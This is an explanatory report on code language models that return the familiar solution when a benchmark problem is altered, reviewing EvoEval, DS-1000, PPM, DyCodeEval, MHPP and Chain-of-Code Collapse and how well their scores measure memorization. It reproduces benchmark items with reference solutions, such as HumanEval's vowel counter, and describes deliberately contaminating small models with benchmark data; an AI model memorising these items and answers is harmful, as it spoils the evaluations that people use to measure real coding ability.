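# When code models return the familiar solution to an altered programming problem

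## What does it mean for a code model to solve the wrong, familiar problem?

A code model is a language model that writes programs from plain-language descriptions. Researchers have mostly tested these models on published sets of small programming problems, and the best-known problems have been on the web, with their solutions, for about five years. When someone changes one requirement in a well-known problem, a model sometimes writes the program that solved the original version. The program runs without an error message but doesn't meet the changed requirement.

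Counting vowels makes a good example. Problem 64 of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises, asks for a function `vowels_count` that takes a word and returns the number of vowels in it. The vowels are a, e, i, o and u, and y counts as well when it is the last letter. Two examples come with the text: "abcde" gives 2 and "ACEDY" gives 3. The published solution, which anyone can read in Artificial Analysis' *HumanEval Question 64*, comes to this in slightly condensed form:

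```python
def vowels_count(s):
    count = sum(ch in "aeiouAEIOU" for ch in s)
    if s[-1] in "yY":
        count += 1
    return count
```

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had GPT-4 write changed versions of HumanEval problems for a benchmark suite they named EvoEval. One of their versions of the vowel problem adds a short sentence at the end: "Only count the lowercase vowels." A correct program now needs two small changes, one in the list of letters and one in the rule for y:

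```python
def vowels_count(s):
    count = sum(ch in "aeiou" for ch in s)
    if s[-1] == "y":
        count += 1
    return count
```

Given "abcde", both functions return 2. Given "ACEDY", the old one returns 3 and the new one returns 0, because every letter in the word is a capital. A model that reads the changed text but writes the old function has solved the familiar problem instead of the one it was given. Xia and colleagues made such small changes to find out whether a model was only memorizing the benchmark.

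### How a code model is tested

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that OpenAI created to measure Codex, the model family behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Each problem has a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a docstring (the description underneath, often with examples), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which call the function on some input and check the output. The model receives only the signature and the docstring. A sandbox, or sealed-off computing environment, then runs the model's code against the tests. If any test fails, the problem counts as unsolved.

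The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first program passes all tests. It belongs to a family of scores, pass@k, which allow the model k attempts at each problem. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n programs per problem, counting the c programs that pass, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

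The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. With k = 1, the expression reduces to c/n, so a problem on which 50 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.25. For EvoEval, Xia and colleagues instead set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model's output deterministic, and took one program per problem.

Running the code is a more reliable test than comparing its text with the reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher scores than correct ones on BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts. In the vowel problem, the two functions above differ by a few characters, so a model that returned the old function for the new task would get a nearly perfect overlap score.

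But running the code only helps if the tests include inputs for which the original and altered problems have different answers. The old function would pass a test suite for the lowercase task that contained only "abcde". For a similar reason, later researchers extended HumanEval's tests to an average of 764 per problem in HumanEval+. Xia and colleagues reused those tests for their subtly changed problems, running the model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

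Even with perfect tests, pass@1 does not show why a program failed. A program that counts capital vowels because the old problem required them scores zero on the lowercase task, and so does a program that crashes on its first line. A low pass@1 on changed problems could therefore come from a model that keeps returning to old solutions or from one that makes unrelated mistakes.

Researchers also commonly alter MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes MBPP as about 1,000 crowd-sourced Python problems for entry-level programmers, worded more simply and directly than HumanEval's and with more loops and conditionals.

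OpenAI's team wrote HumanEval by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, which already held solutions to problems from many sources. More than ten public repositories had answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone. Writing new problems avoided this for a while, but the team then released HumanEval on GitHub for others to use, and people copied it. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists every problem alongside its solution and tests. By 2024, Xia and colleagues could point to example solutions to both HumanEval and MBPP in third-party repositories. Any developer who gathers training text from the open web after 2021 has to make a deliberate effort to avoid these solutions.

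### Reversion, partial adaptation and ordinary error

The original problem is the programming problem in its widely published form, here HumanEval's vowel counter, and the original (or canonical) solution is a program that solves it correctly. An altered problem changes at least one requirement so that the original solution is wrong. A reference solution is the program that a benchmark supplies as correct for a given problem, whether original or altered, so the lowercase task has its own reference solution.

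A semantics-changing edit, such as "Only count the lowercase vowels", changes which programs are correct. A semantics-preserving edit rewords the task without changing which programs are correct, for example "Return how many vowels the word contains, treating a final y as a vowel", with both examples kept. The original description lists the vowels in lowercase and never mentions capitals, so only the example "ACEDY" shows that capitals count. Removing that example would change the task, or at least make it ambiguous, even if the description stayed the same.

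A discriminating input is a test input on which the original and the altered problem require different outputs. "ACEDY" is one and "abcde" is not. With such inputs in hand, wrong programs for the lowercase task begin to look different from one another:

| Program written for the lowercase task | "abcde" | "ACEDY" | "key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Original solution, unchanged | 2 | 3 | 2 |
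| Lowercase list, but a final capital Y still counts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowercase list, but no rule for y at all | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The unchanged original solution is a reversion, meaning code written for the altered problem that behaves like the original solution. The program that shortens the list of letters but still accepts a capital Y is a partial adaptation, because it makes part of the change and otherwise keeps the old behaviour. The program with no rule for y is simply wrong. It gets "ACEDY" right but fails on "key", where the original and altered problems require the same answer, so the original problem doesn't explain its mistake.

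GPT-4 adapted only partly to the change in another EvoEval problem. In problem 3 of HumanEval, a bank account starts at zero, and the program must determine whether the balance ever falls below zero. In the EvoEval version, the starting balance and the threshold are both one. GPT-4 changed the threshold to one but left the starting balance at zero. Its program gets both examples in the task text right, but for a deposit of 3 followed by a withdrawal of 3, it wrongly reports that the balance fell below one. The correct balance goes from 1 to 4 and back to 1. Xia and colleagues present this program as a failed solution.

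But the edit raises the starting balance and the threshold by the same amount, so the new account falls below one on exactly the lists of deposits and withdrawals that take the old account below zero. The original solution, under its new function name, would have passed every possible test. GPT-4 failed because it adapted that solution only halfway. The edit changed the wording of two requirements but not the set of correct programs, so it is semantics-preserving by the definition above, even though it appears in a part of EvoEval meant for changes of meaning. Showing that an edit changes the task requires finding a discriminating input, one for which the original and edited problems require different outputs.

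### Three explanations for a wrong answer

If a model returns the old vowel counter for the lowercase task, one explanation is that it is recalling problem 64 and its solution from training, where they may have appeared many times. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. Here, nearly all of that text is identical to the published problem: the function name, the opening sentence, the list of vowels, and the odd rule about y. The familiar code is therefore a likely continuation, and one short sentence at the end of the prompt may not be enough to change that.

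Another explanation is habit, which doesn't require the model to have memorized problem 64. Programmers who count vowels in Python usually count both cases. Guha's (2025) *Solution to JK Contest #1 Problem*, which is unrelated to HumanEval, checks each character against a single string containing the five vowels in both cases. A vowel-counting exercise on the contest site Kattis states that both uppercase and lowercase vowels count. A model that had read thousands of such programs but had never seen HumanEval might well write `"aeiouAEIOU"` out of the same habit as a human programmer.

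The remaining explanation is that the altered problem was harder than the original, or unclear, and the model failed for that ordinary reason. The lowercase vowel counter is if anything a little simpler than the original, so difficulty doesn't plausibly explain that failure. Unclear wording is a more serious concern. GPT-4 wrote the EvoEval problems, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that its first drafts could contain contradictory sentences or wrong examples, so they added rounds of automatic repair and then checked every problem by hand. If the old example, in which "ACEDY" gives 3, had been left under the new sentence about lowercase vowels, no program could have satisfied both, and an answer of 3 could not fairly have been counted as the model's mistake.

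These explanations predict different things. If recall is the main cause, reversion should depend on whether the problem and its solution were public before the model's training, and a newly invented problem should not cause it. If habit is the main cause, the model should also go wrong on a new problem whose requirement goes against common practice. If the altered problems are just harder, the wrong outputs should be scattered, and should appear on inputs like "key" about as often as on "ACEDY". Unclear wording is harder to identify as a cause, because a model that cannot understand an instruction may solve the usual version of the task and produce code that looks exactly like a reversion.

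A single wrong vowel counter cannot show whether the model acted from recall or habit. Either could produce the string `"aeiouAEIOU"`, and the rule about y does not help distinguish them, since the altered text still contains it. The two causes can also mix within one model, and even within one program. The distinction matters in practice because a company's private code has no published solution for a model to recall. A recall problem would therefore mostly distort benchmark scores, while a habit would also affect private code.

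### When reuse becomes a fault

Models, like programmers, can reasonably reuse code they have seen before. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point and tests models on altered problems from an extended version of MBPP and from a harder benchmark, BigCodeBench. Correct programs share library calls, boilerplate and standard algorithms, so similarity to existing code is weak evidence of a fault. The correct answer to the lowercase vowel task, for example, is a near-copy of the original solution.

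The model's mistake is to keep the part of the familiar solution that the new requirement rules out. Zhang and colleagues define harmful memorization by this behaviour. A model shows it when it solves the original task, fails the altered one, and writes code for the altered one that stays very close to the original solution. They say explicitly that they are not making a claim about what was in the training data. This seems the right approach, because an observer can establish the behaviour from the programs alone but needs further evidence to establish its cause. However, the word "memorization" in their title implies more than their definition covers, so "reversion" is a safer term for what anyone has observed.

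### Why the question survives saturated benchmarks

HumanEval is no longer a hard test. In 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of it with one program per problem, and GPT-3 solved none. When Xia and colleagues ran it in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus all solved between 82% and 84%. They already described the top of the table as saturated, meaning that the best models scored too closely for the test to rank them. The leading models of October 2026 are several generations newer. Some researchers now use saturated benchmarks to create harder tests. *BenchEvolver*, a 2026 conference paper, turns problems from two later benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, into tasks that are difficult even for the model that generates them.

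Reversion differs from difficulty, and a model that scores highly on the original problems can still revert. If anything, a high score makes reversion easier to study. A model that cannot count vowels at all has no old solution to fall back on, so its failure on the lowercase version reveals very little. Failure is more informative when the model solves the original every time but fails after a one-sentence change, because the failure can then be linked to that change. Such requests are also common in ordinary work, where a programmer wants the standard solution with one exception that matters to the business.

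A current model would very probably pass the lowercase vowel task, but that would be weaker evidence than it seems, because EvoEval has been public since 2024. Each of its records contains the altered text, a reference solution and the name of the original HumanEval problem. A model trained since then may have been trained on the altered version too, so testing how it handles a changed requirement requires changing the problem again.

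## How far do scores fall on HumanEval problems rewritten by a language model?

More than a year before EvoEval, researchers were changing public problems by hand so that memorized answers would no longer work. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, built a test of data-science programming from questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. They suspected that a model trained on the site might recall the posted answers, and they first checked this on a smaller set of problems, numpy-100. This is a list of 100 short exercises for NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers, and GitHub users had copied it more than 4,700 times.

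Lai and colleagues tested Codex-002, the best public model on DS-1000 at the time, on 20 of the exercises and on versions edited in two ways. Surface perturbations reword the task or change the code around it without changing its meaning. Semantic perturbations change the correct program but keep the task about as hard for a person, for instance by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. Codex-002 wrote ten programs per exercise. It was right 72.5% of the time on the originals, 50.8% after surface edits and 23.6% after semantic edits. In 36% of the cases with a semantic edit, it still gave the original answer. If a case means one generated program, the original answer accounts for nearly half of the failures after semantic edits.

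The sample is tiny, though, and one of the published examples shows how the 36% could be too high. The original exercise is to find the position of the 100th element in a three-dimensional array. Python counts from zero, so the reference solution passes 99 to NumPy. The edited exercise changes the 100th element to the 99th, so the correct program passes 98. A model that doesn't adjust for counting from zero will copy 99 from the new text and produce a program identical to the old solution, even if it has memorized nothing.

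Codex-002 scored almost 22 points lower on the surface edits, even though these edits did not change the correct program. The drop could occur because the model recalls a solution only when the wording is familiar, or because it is sensitive to changes in wording generally.

DS-1000 contains 451 Stack Overflow questions and 549 edited versions of them. The 152 surface edits paraphrase the question, replace its example data or change the format of the surrounding code. The 235 semantic edits swap one operation for a related one (such as asking for the exponential of each column instead of the inverse), move the required row or column, reverse the order of the output, or ask for a different data type. The other 162 are "difficult rewrites", which combine several edits or add something harder, such as interpreting a statistical test as well as running it.

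Scores fell much less on DS-1000's Stack Overflow problems than on its numpy-100 exercises. Codex-002 lost 3.4 points on surface edits (53.2% to 49.8%), 9.0 on semantic edits (47.2% to 38.2%) and 25.8 on difficult rewrites (46.8% to 21.0%). The starting scores differ because Lai and colleagues applied each type of edit to a different subset of problems. They attribute the smaller drops to the web holding far fewer copies of a typical Stack Overflow answer than of numpy-100. That is plausible, but a DS-1000 problem also averages 140 words, while a numpy-100 exercise is a single sentence, so an edited DS-1000 problem can give the model more reminders of what has changed.

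Codex-002's score fell by almost three times as many points on the difficult rewrites as on the semantic edits. Changing a problem in a way that also makes it harder will cause a large fall whether or not the model has memorized anything.

To turn a "min" problem into a "max" problem by hand, the annotators had to find every "smallest" and "minimum" in the text and then update the surrounding code, the reference solution and the tests. Five of the authors spent about 1,200 hours on the whole benchmark. They also required their tests to reject programs they knew were wrong, such as the solution to a differently perturbed version of the same question, so the tests had to include inputs on which those programs give the wrong output.

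### How GPT-4 rewrote the problems

EvoEval hands most of this work to GPT-4. Xia and colleagues describe a pipeline that runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a HumanEval problem with a transformation prompt, an instruction for one particular kind of change, and writes a new problem in the same format.
2. GPT-4 writes a solution to the new problem and takes test inputs from the description, or invents some. Running the solution on these inputs produces the expected outputs.
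3. GPT-4 uses the inputs and outputs to add examples to the description or to correct the ones already there.
4. GPT-4 solves the revised problem again. If the two solutions give the same outputs on the test inputs, the automatic stage ends. If they differ, GPT-4 rephrases the problem and the cycle repeats.
5. The researchers read every problem and its reference solution, repair what is still wrong, and generate more tests.

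The comparison in step 4 is a self-consistency check, which assumes that a clear problem should lead the same model to the same answer twice. It catches ambiguity fairly well, but it can't catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes both times. Suppose GPT-4 writes the lowercase vowel task and then solves it twice with the original problem's vowel counter. The two solutions agree, so the output 3 for "ACEDY" goes into the description as a correct example. Only the human reader in step 5 can notice that the task contradicts itself.

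The human readers missed at least one faulty edit, the bank-account problem in which the new starting balance and the new threshold cancel out. The transformation prompt for small changes lists "replace zero with one" as an example of a suitable edit, and GPT-4 seems to have followed it by replacing both zeros.

Xia and colleagues wrote seven transformation prompts, one for each of seven sets, which have 828 problems in total. The sets differ widely, as their versions of the vowel-counting problem show. In DIFFICULT, the function also takes a custom list of vowels. In CREATIVE, it becomes a function that invents aliases. COMBINE merges the problem with one about planets, and the task is to find the vowels in each planet's name, in order of orbit. TOOL_USE supplies a function that checks whether a letter is a vowel. Only SUBTLE leaves the problem nearly unchanged.

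| Set | Problems | Change made by GPT-4 | Does the required program change? | Average relative fall from HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFFICULT | 100 | Extra constraints, rarer requirements or more reasoning steps | Yes | 58.7% |
| CREATIVE | 100 | A new problem with an unusual story | Yes | 50.2% |
| SUBTLE | 100 | One small change to a requirement | Yes, with at least one exception | 5.0% |
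| COMBINE | 100 | Two problems merged into one | Yes | 78.1% |
| TOOL_USE | 100 | A new problem with helper functions supplied | Yes | 4.9% |
| VERBOSE | 164 | The same problem in more words | No | 3.4% for instruction-tuned models; base models rose 0.5% |
| CONCISE | 164 | The same problem in fewer words | No | 4.0% for instruction-tuned models; base models rose 2.1% |

Falls are relative to the HumanEval score, so a model that goes from 80% to 40% has fallen by 50%. GPT-4 scored 82.3% on HumanEval and 52% on DIFFICULT, a drop of 30 points and a relative fall of 37%. Across all 51 models and the five semantics-changing sets, the average fall was 39.4%, and falls for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 47.7%.

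The paper's headline figure of 39.4% is the plain average of the five percentages in the table, and COMBINE alone accounts for almost 16 of those points. A sixth prompt for an even harder kind of problem would have raised the average with the same models. The figure shows that a high HumanEval score doesn't carry over to harder problems, but it doesn't measure how much of that score came from memory.

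### What the harder sets can and can't show

Xia and colleagues write that the large drops in some models' scores point to possible data leakage, meaning that benchmark solutions got into the training data. For most of the sets, though, the difficulty of the problems explains the drops well enough without leakage.

COMBINE is the clearest case. GPT-4 could solve both parent problems for 93 of the 100 merged problems, but it solved only 50 of those 93 merged problems. Merging may introduce new logic, so the team also built a simpler set of 1,074 problems in which the program only feeds the result of one HumanEval function into another. Of the problems whose parents each model could solve, GPT-4 solved 75.2% and GPT-4 Turbo only 47.2%. Combining two known steps is evidently hard for these models even without new logic. A merged problem also has no single familiar solution that a model could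 return by mistake.

Scores fall by only 4.9% on TOOL_USE because its problems are harder but come with helper functions that nearly offset the added difficulty. When the team removed the helpers, the models solved 28.6% of the problems on average, and supplying them raised scores by 81.3%.

One experiment in the paper makes problems easier instead of harder. GPT-4 split 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each. Of the 47 originals that GPT-4 could solve, it solved both halves for only 37, or 78.7%. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may be recovering remembered solutions and can't use the ideas inside them. But requiring both halves to pass is strict. Counted individually, GPT-4 solved 87 of the 100 halves (87%), compared with 47 of the 50 originals (94%). A handful of unclear descriptions could produce that seven-point difference.

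### The two baselines for SUBTLE

SUBTLE is the only set that changes what the program must do while keeping the difficulty roughly constant. Its prompt allows four kinds of edit, of which only the first clearly adds work: adding a requirement, inverting one, replacing one with something similar, or changing a constant.

When Xia and colleagues compared each altered problem in SUBTLE with its own original, scores fell by an average of 24.0%. The table shows a fall of only 5.0% because it compares the 100 altered problems with all 164 HumanEval problems, and the 100 that GPT-4 altered were easier than average to begin with.

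The 100 originals were also easier for the models than HumanEval as a whole. The models' SUBTLE score was 95% of their score on all of HumanEval and 76% of their score on the 100 originals, so their score on the originals was about 1.25 times their score on the full benchmark (0.95 / 0.76 = 1.25). The 24.0% drop is the better measure because it compares the same underlying problems before and after editing. Loosely speaking, after a small edit, the models failed one in four of the problems they could solve in the published form.

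Not every model can have fallen by the average amount, though. Claude 3 Opus solved 81 of the SUBTLE problems and GPT-4 Turbo solved 82, so even if they had solved all 100 originals, their falls could not have exceeded 19% and 18%. GPT-4 solved 76, so its fall could have reached 24% only if it had solved every original. The average must largely reflect bigger falls by weaker models.

### Is the difference between base and instruction-tuned models real?

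Base models have learned only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests. On SUBTLE, scores fell by 7.6% on average for instruction-tuned models and by less than 1% for base models. Xia and colleagues find this surprising, since a model trained to follow instructions ought to respond to a changed instruction. They interpret the result as a sign of memorization or contamination, which is the paper's strongest claim about memory.

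I'd expect the reverse too, but the comparison uses the wrong baseline.

Both percentages measure the fall from the score on all of HumanEval, but the 100 problems chosen for rewriting were easier than the full set, which helps weaker models more. No base model scored above 60.4% on HumanEval, while the best instruction-tuned models scored above 80% and had little room to gain. The easier originals could therefore hide a real fall among the base models. A fair test would repeat the split using scores on the 100 originals as the baseline, but the paper reports only the overall fall from that baseline, 24.0%.

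Individual base models also vary widely around their average. The 70-billion-parameter Code Llama fell from 60.4% on HumanEval to 49% on SUBTLE, a relative drop of 19%, while Google's Gemma 7B rose from 31.7% to 40%, a relative gain of 26%. Because such changes offset each other, an average change near zero doesn't mean that the familiar solution has no effect on base models.

The base version of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B scored 45.1% on HumanEval and 47% on SUBTLE, while the instruction-tuned version scored 74.4% and 61%. Only the tuned version's score fell, which fits the general pattern. But the tuned version still solved 14 more of the altered problems, so a programmer with an unusual requirement would have been better off using it, even though it looks more contaminated.

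VERBOSE and CONCISE give better evidence of some difference between instruction-tuned and base models, because they cover all 164 problems and so need no correction for easier originals. Instruction-tuned models lost 3.4% and 4.0% on them, while base models gained slightly. The tuned models seem to depend more on HumanEval's exact wording, but for a model that solves 115 of the 164 problems, a 4% loss is only four or five problems. The original solution also remains correct in both sets, so reverting to it can't explain the loss.

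### How much weight SUBTLE can bear

Each model's score is imprecise because it comes from 100 problems, with one program per problem. A score of 76% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. Xia and colleagues remark that small changes affect Claude 3 less than they affect GPT-4, but the two models differ by five problems, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

The average over 51 models is steadier, though less so than 51 independent models would make it. At least ten of the 51 are versions or descendants of Code Llama, and they probably behave alike in many ways. All the models also face the same 100 edited problems, so a badly edited problem counts against every one of them. Still, the fall on SUBTLE is very likely real, because bad edits would have to make about a quarter of the problems unsolvable to produce the whole 24.0%, and it is hard to believe that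 the human reviewers overlooked that many.

GPT-4 wrote the problems and drafted the reference solutions before being tested on them, but this is less of a concern than it first appears, because it still failed 48 of the DIFFICULT problems and 24 of the SUBTLE ones. On SUBTLE it finished behind both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The pipeline does favour problems on which two GPT-4 solutions agree, which should help GPT-4, and it came first on DIFFICULT, CREATIVE and COMBINE.

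The larger gap is that Xia and colleagues did not count how many of the wrong programs behave like the old solution. Their appendix prints one failed GPT-4 program for each set, and the one for SUBTLE is the half-adapted bank-account program. The 24.0% may consist mostly of reversions, or mostly of partial adaptations and unrelated slips. The team published every program the models wrote, so anyone could do the count.

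### Other ways of generating new problems

Other researchers have generated new problems from HumanEval and MBPP by different methods, some shortly before EvoEval and some after it. Their results are easy to confuse with EvoEval's because all of them report lower scores on "new" versions of old problems. A lower score can reflect reversion only if the new version requires a different program.

*PPM* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) appends one sentence to a problem, adding a further step to perform on the output. For the vowel counter, the added step might be to increase every integer in the result by 7. The correct output for "abcde" is then 9 instead of 2, and the old solution fails on every input. A program draws the number at random and builds the new reference solution by running the old one and then the added step. This avoids any dependence on GPT-4's judgement and, in a case like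 this one, guarantees an input on which the old and new solutions give different outputs. SUBTLE does not guarantee such an input.

Scores fell sharply when the rewrite added a step to the problem. CodeGen 6B, the best of the eight small models tested, dropped from 24% on HumanEval to 3% or 2%, depending on whether the added step also changed the data type. On MBPP it dropped from 39% to 4% or 6%. Swapping individual words in the description, which doesn't change the required program, lowered its HumanEval score only from 24% to 22%.

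These numbers don't necessarily show massive reversion. The models had between one and about six billion parameters and struggled with the plain problems. Chen and colleagues tested the added steps on their own as a control for difficulty, but a model that can do each step separately may still fail to combine them, as GPT-4 did on a quarter of EvoEval's plain combinations. In a 2025 paper with two other colleagues, Simin Chen, PPM's lead author, lists PPM among the approaches that leave it unclear whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or a harder problem.

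*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) changes the story of a problem but keeps the task the same. It has Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a setting such as banking or healthcare, assign a meaning to each input in that setting, and rewrite the description to fit. A further prompt checks that the original reference solution still solves the rewritten problem. In the paper's example, a plain request to split a string into words becomes a long assignment for the developer of a recommendation system. Because the required program doesn't change, a model that recognizes the original problem and writes out the remembered solution gets full marks.

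In one experiment, the researchers deliberately contaminated small Llama models by training them on the benchmark problems, then tested them on both the published and the rewritten versions. With three attempts per problem, the share of problems Llama 3.2 1B solved rose from 22% to 82% on the published text but fell from 17% to 13% on the rewritten text. For the 3B model, the share rose from 35% to 88% on the published text and fell from 31% to 24% on the rewritten text.

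So these models had memorized solutions that they could produce only when the prompt resembled the original wording. DyCodeEval gives a problem a new story, which removes the cue for recall, while SUBTLE edits one sentence and leaves almost all of the cue in place. If a model has memorized HumanEval in this way, it should return the old solution on SUBTLE but perform on DyCodeEval as if it had never seen the problem. A fall in score on one kind of test therefore can't be treated as a measure of the fall on the other.

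Among ordinary models, Chen and colleagues suspect contamination in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, because its published scores on both benchmarks were higher than its scores on the rewritten problems would suggest. Most other models also scored somewhat lower on the rewritten problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, fell from 72% to 64% with three attempts. Flaws in the rewritten problems may explain part of the drop. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 95% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrites were consistent with the original, compared with 83% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also found that some descriptions contained enough extra information that they could confuse a reader.

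*MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents 210 new Python problems in seven categories, all written by human annotators. One category, Redefinition, sounds close to altered problems, because each of its 30 problems introduces and explains concepts or rules that contradict the usual ones. But the annotators wrote these problems from scratch and were forbidden to adapt existing ones. Since the problems have no earlier version, a model can fall back on a general habit but not on a published solution.

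GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo all did better on Redefinition problems than in any other category. GPT-4o solved 60.1% of them on its first attempt, against 51.1% overall. The figures were 58.6% against 45.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and 39.6% against 29.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is weak evidence, since each category has only 30 problems and the categories differ in difficulty for many other reasons. But it suggests that models of that generation could follow a strange rule when the text spelled it out and the problem wasn't based on a well-known one. If so, their trouble with SUBTLE has less to do with odd requirements in general than with odd requirements inside a familiar text.

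GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the newest models in these comparisons, date from 2024, so scores on SUBTLE may not fall by the same amount for the leading models of October 2026. The strongest models already lost less than the average in 2024, and newer ones may have trained on EvoEval itself.

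## What does the wrong code look like?

Scores on altered problems show how often models fail, but someone has to read the programs to find out whether a model returned to the old solution. Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) printed parts of several such programs in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*. They took 100 LeetCode problems (short exercises in the style of job interviews) from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rewrite each one in seven ways.

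Five of the rewrites are meant to keep the required program the same, for instance by turning the task into a story or adding irrelevant constraints. The other two, which Roh and colleagues call negations, change it. A hard negation inverts the goal, such as by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. A soft negation is milder, such as asking for "non-decreasing" instead of "increasing".

Nine models then attempted the rewritten problems: Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Llama 3.1 8B itself, and two small models (7B and 14B) trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The newest date from the first half of 2025, so the cases below illustrate kinds of failure but don't show how often the leading models of October 2026 fail.

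### Minimise, and the program maximises

In one of the problems, maximumOr, the program gets a list of numbers and k doublings, which it must use to make the bitwise OR of the list as large as possible. (A bitwise OR combines numbers in binary, writing a 1 in each position where any of them has a 1.) In the altered problem, the program must make the OR as small as possible.

For the list [12, 9] and one doubling, the largest value is 30, from doubling the 9. Doubling the 12 gives 25, and doubling nothing gives 13, so the right answer to the altered problem is 25 if the doubling is compulsory and 13 if it is optional. Gemini 2.5 Flash's program returned 30. Roh and colleagues call this "archetype override", and this report calls it a reversion.

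Gemini did the same with min_extra_char. In the original problem, the program splits a string into dictionary words so that as few letters as possible are left over. For example, "leetscode" splits into "leet" and "code" with one letter left. The altered problem requires the largest number of leftover letters, but Gemini's program still computed the smallest.

The inverted problem is trivial. A program can always leave every letter over by using no words, so the correct solution is to return the length of the string. A programmer given this request would probably suspect a typing error and ask about it. Gemini couldn't get clarification, and we can't tell from its code alone whether it missed the change or treated it as a mistake.

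### A half-adapted program that turns out to be right

The problem matrixSum works in rounds. In each round of the original, the program removes the largest number from every row of a grid, picks the largest of the removed numbers and adds it to a score, until the grid is empty. The altered version removes the smallest number from every row, picks the smallest of those and subtracts it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's program comes to this in condensed form:

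```python
for row in nums:
    row.sort()
for j in reversed(range(num_cols)):
    score -= min(row[j] for row in nums)
```

Roh and colleagues present Gemini's program, which failed its test, as a partial adaptation. It picks the minimum and subtracts it, as the new text requires, but still removes the largest number from each row first.

Yet Gemini's program gives the correct answer for every grid. Once the rows are sorted, each round removes one column, and the program subtracts the smallest number in that column. It works from right to left instead of left to right, which changes the order of the subtractions but not their total. With the rows [1, 5] and [2, 3], the altered task subtracts 1 and then 3, while Gemini's program subtracts 3 and then 1. Both end at −4. The original problem's answer is 7, and the most likely reason the program failed is that the test still required the original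 answer.

This program contains the old step, but the step does no harm, which shows why a reader can't identify a partial adaptation from the code alone. GPT-4's bank-account program from EvoEval is a better example because it gives wrong answers on some inputs.

### Tests that rewarded the old answer

Gemini's reversion on maximumOr passed its test. The rewriting had changed the problem text, but the expected output was still 30. Roh and colleagues found the same mismatch in other problems, and the cases in their appendix show what it did to the results:

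| Problem and request after the change | Original answer | Altered answer | Expected output in the test | Programs that passed | Programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sumOfSquares: sum the squares at positions that do not divide the list's length | 21 | 9 | 21 | DeepSeek 14B (21) | Llama 3.1 8B (9) |
| count_seniors: count passengers aged 60 or under | 2 | 1 | 2 | Qwen2.5-Coder (2) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek 14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash (all 1) |
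| countBeautifulPairs: count pairs whose chosen digits share a factor | 7 | 3 | 3 for Llama, 0 for the others | Llama 3.1 8B (3) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (3), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek 14B (both 7) |

On the first two problems, every program that followed the new instruction failed and every program that ignored it passed. On the third, Llama and Gemini both gave the correct answer, 3, but only Llama passed, because the expected output for the other models was 0, which is wrong for both versions of the problem. Claude and DeepSeek did revert to the original problem and gave its correct answer, 7.

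DeepSeek 14B reverted on two of these three problems but adapted on count_seniors, where the change amounts to replacing "greater than 60" with "at most 60". Claude 3.7 Sonnet also adapted there but reverted on the pairs. So the same model can revert on some problems and adapt on others, even when the change is only one line.

### What remains of the negation scores

Under hard negation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported score fell from 95.0% to 42.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 90.0% to 15.0%. But where a test kept the old expected output, a model that passed had reverted to the original solution, and one that failed may have followed the altered instructions. Qwen2.5-Coder, which has the highest hard-negation score at 47.2%, passed count_seniors by ignoring the instruction.

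Swapping passes and failures wouldn't correct the scores, because at least one test had the correct new answer, at least one had an answer that fits neither version, and nobody has counted how many there are of each kind. Claude's score also fell from 90% to 50% when Llama only reworded the problems as games. That change should have left the old solution correct, so many of Claude's failures must have some other cause.

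The figures are also inconsistent. For every model and both negations, the overall score is higher than each of the scores for easy, medium and hard problems, which is impossible if all four cover the same problems. The percentages for the unmodified problems fit a set of 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard ones. With those numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have solved 22 of the 100 problems under hard negation and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4. Roh and colleagues report that Llama improved from 19.0% to 29.4% under soft negation, but their breakdown by difficulty implies a fall from 19 problems to 11. The overall scores may be based on individual test results instead of whole problems.

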